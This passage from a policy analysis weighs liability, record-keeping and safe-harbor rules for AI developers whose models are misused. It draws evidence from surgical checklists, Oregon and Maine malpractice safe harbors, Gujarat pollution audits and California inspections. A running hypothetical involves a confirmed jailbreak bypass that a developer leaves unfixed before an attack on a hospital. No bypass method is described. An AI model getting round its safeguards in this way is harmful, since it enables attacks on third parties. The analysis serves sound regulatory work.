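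Viscusi's proposal would also protect some analyses made before an accident. If a company's risk analysis followed federal methods and found that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost, plaintiffs could not introduce the analysis unless the company used it. The company would get no protection if the analysis favored the measure and the company still left it out. This rule would reward honest analysis where the risks are well known, as they are for many car parts. It would work badly in the hospital case, where the developer could assume that each account had a 0.5% chance of carrying out an attack, conclude that the $2 million filter wasn't worthwhile, and keep that convenient assumption from the jury.

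### Missing logs

The Future of Life Institute's product bill would allow adverse inferences from missing records, which could increase the expected liability of developers that don't keep them. In the same example, if the lack of a report raised the hospital group's chance of winning to 90%, the developer would face an expected liability of $2.88 million without a report and $1.44 million with one, so it would rather write the report.

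Current federal law rarely goes that far. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The company must also have had a duty to preserve the records because it expected a lawsuit. A developer that routinely deletes chat logs after 30 days, before it has any reason to expect a suit, would usually face no penalty. The rule also doesn't apply to a report that nobody wrote, and neither does the EU's presumption for undisclosed evidence.

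A broader rule would help victims, but it could punish a developer for not producing a finding that never existed, and it would encourage developers to store private conversations for years. A narrower rule could apply only to records that a statute required developers to keep.

### Compulsory records

A duty to write reports doesn't make people write frankly. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that he instructs investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A developer could satisfy a record-keeping law with documents that are accurate but too bland to help its engineers.

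Automatic records avoid much of this problem because nobody has to choose the wording. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) treats the log of what a user and an AI agent did as the main evidence in a lawsuit, and would make detailed logging part of a developer's duty of care. For security breaches, Schwarcz and colleagues similarly suggest software that collects technical evidence separately from the company's own investigation and preserves it for plaintiffs.

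During red-teaming, software could save every prompt and answer with the date and the versions of the model and its filters. A law could give plaintiffs access to these records while keeping engineers' comments on them confidential. The hospital group could then prove that the bypass worked on day 3, but it might not see an engineer's warning that waiting three weeks was reckless. Losing that warning would matter most in a claim for punitive damages. Testers could also try their most worrying ideas outside the logged system, so an auditor would have to check for that.

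### Confidential reports to a regulator

Two federal laws let companies report some cyber incidents to the government without giving up privilege, and one requires critical infrastructure operators to report. Schwarcz and colleagues think this protection does little for candor inside a company, because it covers sharing a report but not the decision to write one. Many lawyers they interviewed answered regulators only orally, and one regulator admitted rarely asking whether a written report existed.

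Confidential reporting would be more useful for AI if the regulator could act quickly. If the hospital developer had reported the bypass on day 3, the regulator could have asked why no interim measure was in place and warned other developers whose models might share the weakness. The hospital group would lose nothing as long as the developer's own log and test results stayed open to discovery. If the law also protected those records, the developer could keep its worst findings from the group by sending them to the government.

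## What compulsory records and safe harbors did in other fields

Laws that require or reward AI safety records are too new for anyone to have measured whether they prevent harm. Medicine, pollution control and workplace safety have had similar rules for longer, and researchers in those fields have measured deaths, emissions and injuries as well as completed paperwork.

### Surgical checklists

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals around the world. Surgical teams went through it aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterward. Deaths fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, and complications, including deaths, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

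Besides the checklist, each of these hospitals had a local project leader, support from management and a full-time data collector. Before introducing the checklist, the local leaders learned what their hospitals were doing badly. Three hospitals also changed where they gave patients antibiotics.

The hospital with the largest fall in complications, from 21.4% to 5.5%, would have had a very poor compliance record. The researchers tracked six safety steps, and this hospital did not complete all six for any patient, before or after. But it gave antibiotics properly to 96% of the patients who needed them, up from 30%.

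From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and the hospitals soon reported using one in at least 98% of operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a change small enough to be due to chance, and the complication rate fell from 3.86% to 3.82%.

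That doesn't prove the checklists did nothing. If the fall in deaths was real, they saved about

0.06% × 106,370 operations ≈ 64 lives

in three months. But the 95% interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so it rules out anything like the near-halving in the eight hospitals.

One possible reason is that hospital staff in Ontario ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist for only 39% of operations. The main doubt about the Ontario hospitals' figures is in the title of an article in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Ontario also did not require formal team training, though 97 of the 101 hospitals ran some kind of program to introduce the checklist.

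Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. In the richer countries of the eight-hospital study, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, and that change could have been chance too. That study had no control group, so some of its improvement may have come from people working better because they knew they were being studied. Critics who had helped to introduce the checklist across Canada objected in Longwoods to the Ontario study's methods and conclusions. The two studies don't show which explanation matters most, but a reported rate of 98% was a poor guide to how much safer patients were.

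A rule that made AI developers report whether they had red-teamed each model would probably also produce rates close to 100%, and a court could learn very little from them. The eight hospitals are a better example because they found out what was going wrong before changing a routine. But attackers, unlike infections, study safeguards and look for ways around them, so a fixed list becomes less useful once they know what is on it.

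Severe misuse is also much rarer than death after surgery, which makes this kind of study hard to repeat. Suppose ten developers each have a 5% chance of a serious attack every year, and a new rule halves it. Over five years, they would average 2.5 attacks in total without the rule and 1.25 with it. If researchers then counted one attack, they would have learned almost nothing, because there would be a 29% chance of one attack or none even if the rule had no effect. They would have to measure something they can observe more often, such as how many hours skilled testers need to get past the safeguards.

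### Safe harbors for doctors

A medical safe harbor protects a doctor who followed an approved guideline. In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Kachalia and colleagues studied what effect a safe harbor would have had in Oregon. Reviewers read old malpractice claim files and asked whether a guideline had applied, whether the doctor had followed it, and whether a safe harbor would have changed the result.

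| Question | Claims |
|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 907 |
| An existing guideline applied | 133 |
| The doctor had followed it | About half of the 133 |
| A safe harbor would have changed the result in the doctor's favor | 3 |
| The patient would have avoided the injury if the doctor had followed a guideline | 41 |

The first two figures come from AHRQ's *Carilion Medical Center*, a set of project profiles from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, and the last two from Ubel (2014), a physician who summarized the study. (The paper's abstract puts the changed results at 1% of 266 claims, which is also about three.)

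A safe harbor would have changed so little because, in most claims, doctors had no guideline to follow. Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, add that doctors who had followed a guideline tended to win anyway. According to Ubel, about 14 more claims would probably have been resolved in patients' favor if patients could also have used the guidelines against doctors. A rule that let both sides use the guidelines would therefore have hurt Oregon's doctors in more cases than it helped them.

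The 41 avoidable injuries are the best argument for a safe harbor. They show what following guidelines could achieve, but not whether legal protection would persuade doctors to follow them. When the Oregon researchers surveyed doctors and other providers, 82% of respondents said a safe harbor would make them follow guidelines more.

In the early 1990s, Maine began a five-year project that gave doctors in four specialties a legal defense if they followed any of 22 approved guidelines. Mello and Kachalia report that only one in five doctors said the project had changed how they practiced, and many said they were already following the guidelines. If the doctors of the 41 Oregon patients had responded as Maine's did, about eight would have changed what they did.

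Researchers studied Maine's project by comparing obstetricians there with their counterparts in Vermont and New Hampshire. Participating doctors improved more than the others at following the guideline for a fetus in distress, and they documented their compliance more. But cesarean rates fell at least as much in the comparison groups, and nobody checked whether babies were healthier. After five years, insurers had reported only one claim in which a doctor used the defense. A similar project in Florida attracted only 20% of obstetricians, and after nearly four years none was known to have used the defense.

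The Oregon result counts against AI safe harbors that depend on detailed standards, because AI has far fewer settled standards than medicine. A standard that covered only biological weapons would not protect a developer sued over ransomware. A developer that restricts a confirmed bypass within three days would probably win most negligence suits even without a safe harbor. Developers' promises that legal protection would make them test more deserve about as much weight as the 82% figure from Oregon.

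Medicine is also an easier case than AI because its guidelines stay current longer. Even so, some observers blamed outdated guidelines for the Maine project's disappointing results. An AI standard could be out of date within months, so somebody would have to pay for continual updates. Mello and Kachalia also mention the risk that professional societies might weaken their guidelines once physicians could use them as a defense. IVOs that compete for developers' business would have a similar incentive to weaken their standards.

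### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on outside audits comes from Gujarat, India, where highly polluting plants must submit a yearly report from a private auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial in 473 plants, conducted with the state regulator.

Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to meet technical standards and renew their certificates every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, less than a proper audit would have cost at most of them, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings. Duflo and colleagues write in a summary of the study that auditors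 reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%.

The researchers put about half of the plants, picked at random, under a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within two weeks.
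- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

In plants under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in the plants under the new system, compared with the others. (A standard deviation measures how much readings normally vary.) Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties because the regulator reserves those for readings far above the limit.

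This is much stronger evidence than the checklist studies, because the researchers chose plants at random and measured the pollution themselves. Its main weakness is that they introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. They have some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy pay helped on its own.

The result should worry supporters of any AI scheme in which developers hire their own verifiers, as they would under Ball's proposal and the FRONTIER Act. ARI's alternative would rotate verifiers and limit how much each one earns from a single developer, but Gujarat already rotated auditors and limited each team's workload, and its audits were still mostly worthless. The better-supported parts of ARI's plan are paying verifiers from a fund that the regulator runs and having the government assign one of them.

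Verifiers' fees would be worth checking in AI too. If 100 hours of expert red-teaming cost $30,000, a verifier that charged the same for a report on 1,000 hours probably didn't do the work.

AI safeguard tests are harder to repeat than smokestack measurements. Two competent engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings, but two red teams can get different results because one is more skilled. A weak team checking a strong team's work might wrongly conclude that a safeguard was sound. The checkers would also need new attacks, since a developer could block only the ones in the first report. There are also too few leading developers for a trial on the scale of 473 plants.

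### Random workplace inspections in California

Government inspectors can look at the hazard directly instead of relying on someone's report. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency, which picked some employers in dangerous industries at random. The study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't.

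Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspected employers lost jobs or sales. Random selection matters because inspectors often visit after an accident, when injuries would probably fall back toward normal even without an inspection.

The study shows that a brief visit from someone with power over the employer can reduce injuries. It doesn't show which part of an inspection helped, since inspectors look at paperwork as well as machines and can impose fines.

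An AI regulator could copy this by testing models on dates that developers can't predict. The benefit would probably fade faster, because a saw guard keeps working after the inspector leaves, but a patched model can fail against a new jailbreak a month later. The benefit would also be hard to measure. Researchers can count injured workers' compensation claims, but victims of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model.

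### Cybersecurity safe harbors

Computer security is the closest of these fields to AI misuse, because its attackers also adapt. Ohio's Data Protection Act, in force since November 2018, gives businesses a defense against tort claims that they failed to prevent a data breach. To use it, a business must have maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's. How extensive the program must be depends partly on the size of the business and the sensitivity of its data.

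Other states have followed with variations. Utah's 2021 law offers a similar defense, but a business can lose that defense if it knew of a threat, did not act in reasonable time, and was breached as a result. Connecticut's law, from the same year, protects only against punitive damages. In 2023, Iowa passed a law similar to Ohio's, and in September 2025, Texas began protecting small businesses from punitive damages.

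Little evidence exists on whether these laws work. No well-known court ruling depends on the Ohio defense, and no well-known study has compared breaches in states with and without such a law. Courts often dismiss data breach suits, or the parties settle them, before a court would examine the defendant's security program. A study would have to separate the law's effect from that of insurers and customers, who already ask for many of the same precautions. Ohio's law is a useful model for drafting an AI safe harbor, but it can't be cited as proof that one would work.

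Ohio's safe harbor gives a business a year to comply when a framework changes, which would be too long for AI. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in both July and August 2026 and released the next version in September. A developer with a year to comply could keep its legal protection while using safeguards that its competitors had replaced several times.

Utah's exception is a much better fit. In the hospital case, the developer confirmed the bypass on day 3 and had done nothing about it by the time of the attack on day 17. If a similar exception applied to AI misuse, the parties would argue over whether two weeks was a reasonable time to wait without an interim measure. If the wait was unreasonable, the written program would not protect the developer.

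### Why some rules changed conduct

| Rule | Who checked | What they checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist in eight hospitals | Trained data collectors and clinical teams | Safety steps and patients' health | Fewer deaths and complications |
| Checklist in Ontario | The hospitals themselves | Whether staff used the checklist | No significant fall in deaths |
| Maine's safe harbor | A screening panel or court, if a patient sued | Compliance with a guideline | More documentation, little change in practice |
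| Gujarat's old audits | Auditors the plants chose and paid | Pollution, at least on paper | Widespread false readings |
| Gujarat's new audits | Assigned auditors, with repeat tests | Pollution | Honest readings and less pollution |
| California's inspections | State inspectors | The workplace | Fewer injuries |
| Ohio's safe harbor | A court, if someone sued | A written program and compliance with it | Unknown |

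In all three cases with clear improvements, someone whose pay did not depend on a favorable finding directly examined the hazard or the harm. The rules with disappointing results relied on reports from the people they covered, on auditors those people had hired, or on a court that might never hear the case. Seven rules in four fields are too few to prove that independent checking caused the improvements, but the Gujarat audits come close to proving it, because the old and new versions ran side by side under the same pollution limits.

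Severe penalties were not enough by themselves. Gujarat could already close a plant or revoke an auditor's certificate, but these powers had little effect while the regulator had no reliable readings to act on. Penalties were not always necessary either. The eight hospitals faced none, and their staff presumably wanted their patients to live. Engineers at an AI developer presumably want to stop ransomware too, though they may have to persuade managers who worry about turning away customers.

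It also mattered whether a rule led to a specific change. Giving antibiotics at the right time prevents infections, so doing it more often helped even a hospital that skipped other steps. Maine's guidelines mostly described what doctors believed they were already doing. An AI rule requiring developers to have a jailbreak policy would be like Maine's guidelines, since the large developers already have one. But a three-day deadline for restricting a confirmed bypass would make some of them act sooner.

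Under a rule like Ontario's, the hospital developer would have published the share of jailbreak reports that it handled according to its policy. If the policy only required staff to consider interim measures, the developer could have counted its response to this bypass as compliant. Under a rule like Gujarat's, an assigned tester might have retried the bypass ten days after the first report, a week before the attack, and found that it still worked. But if testers retried only a random fifth of the reports, as in Gujarat, they would have had an 80% chance of skipping this one. A rule for AI should therefore require testers to retry every severe bypass and a random sample of the rest.
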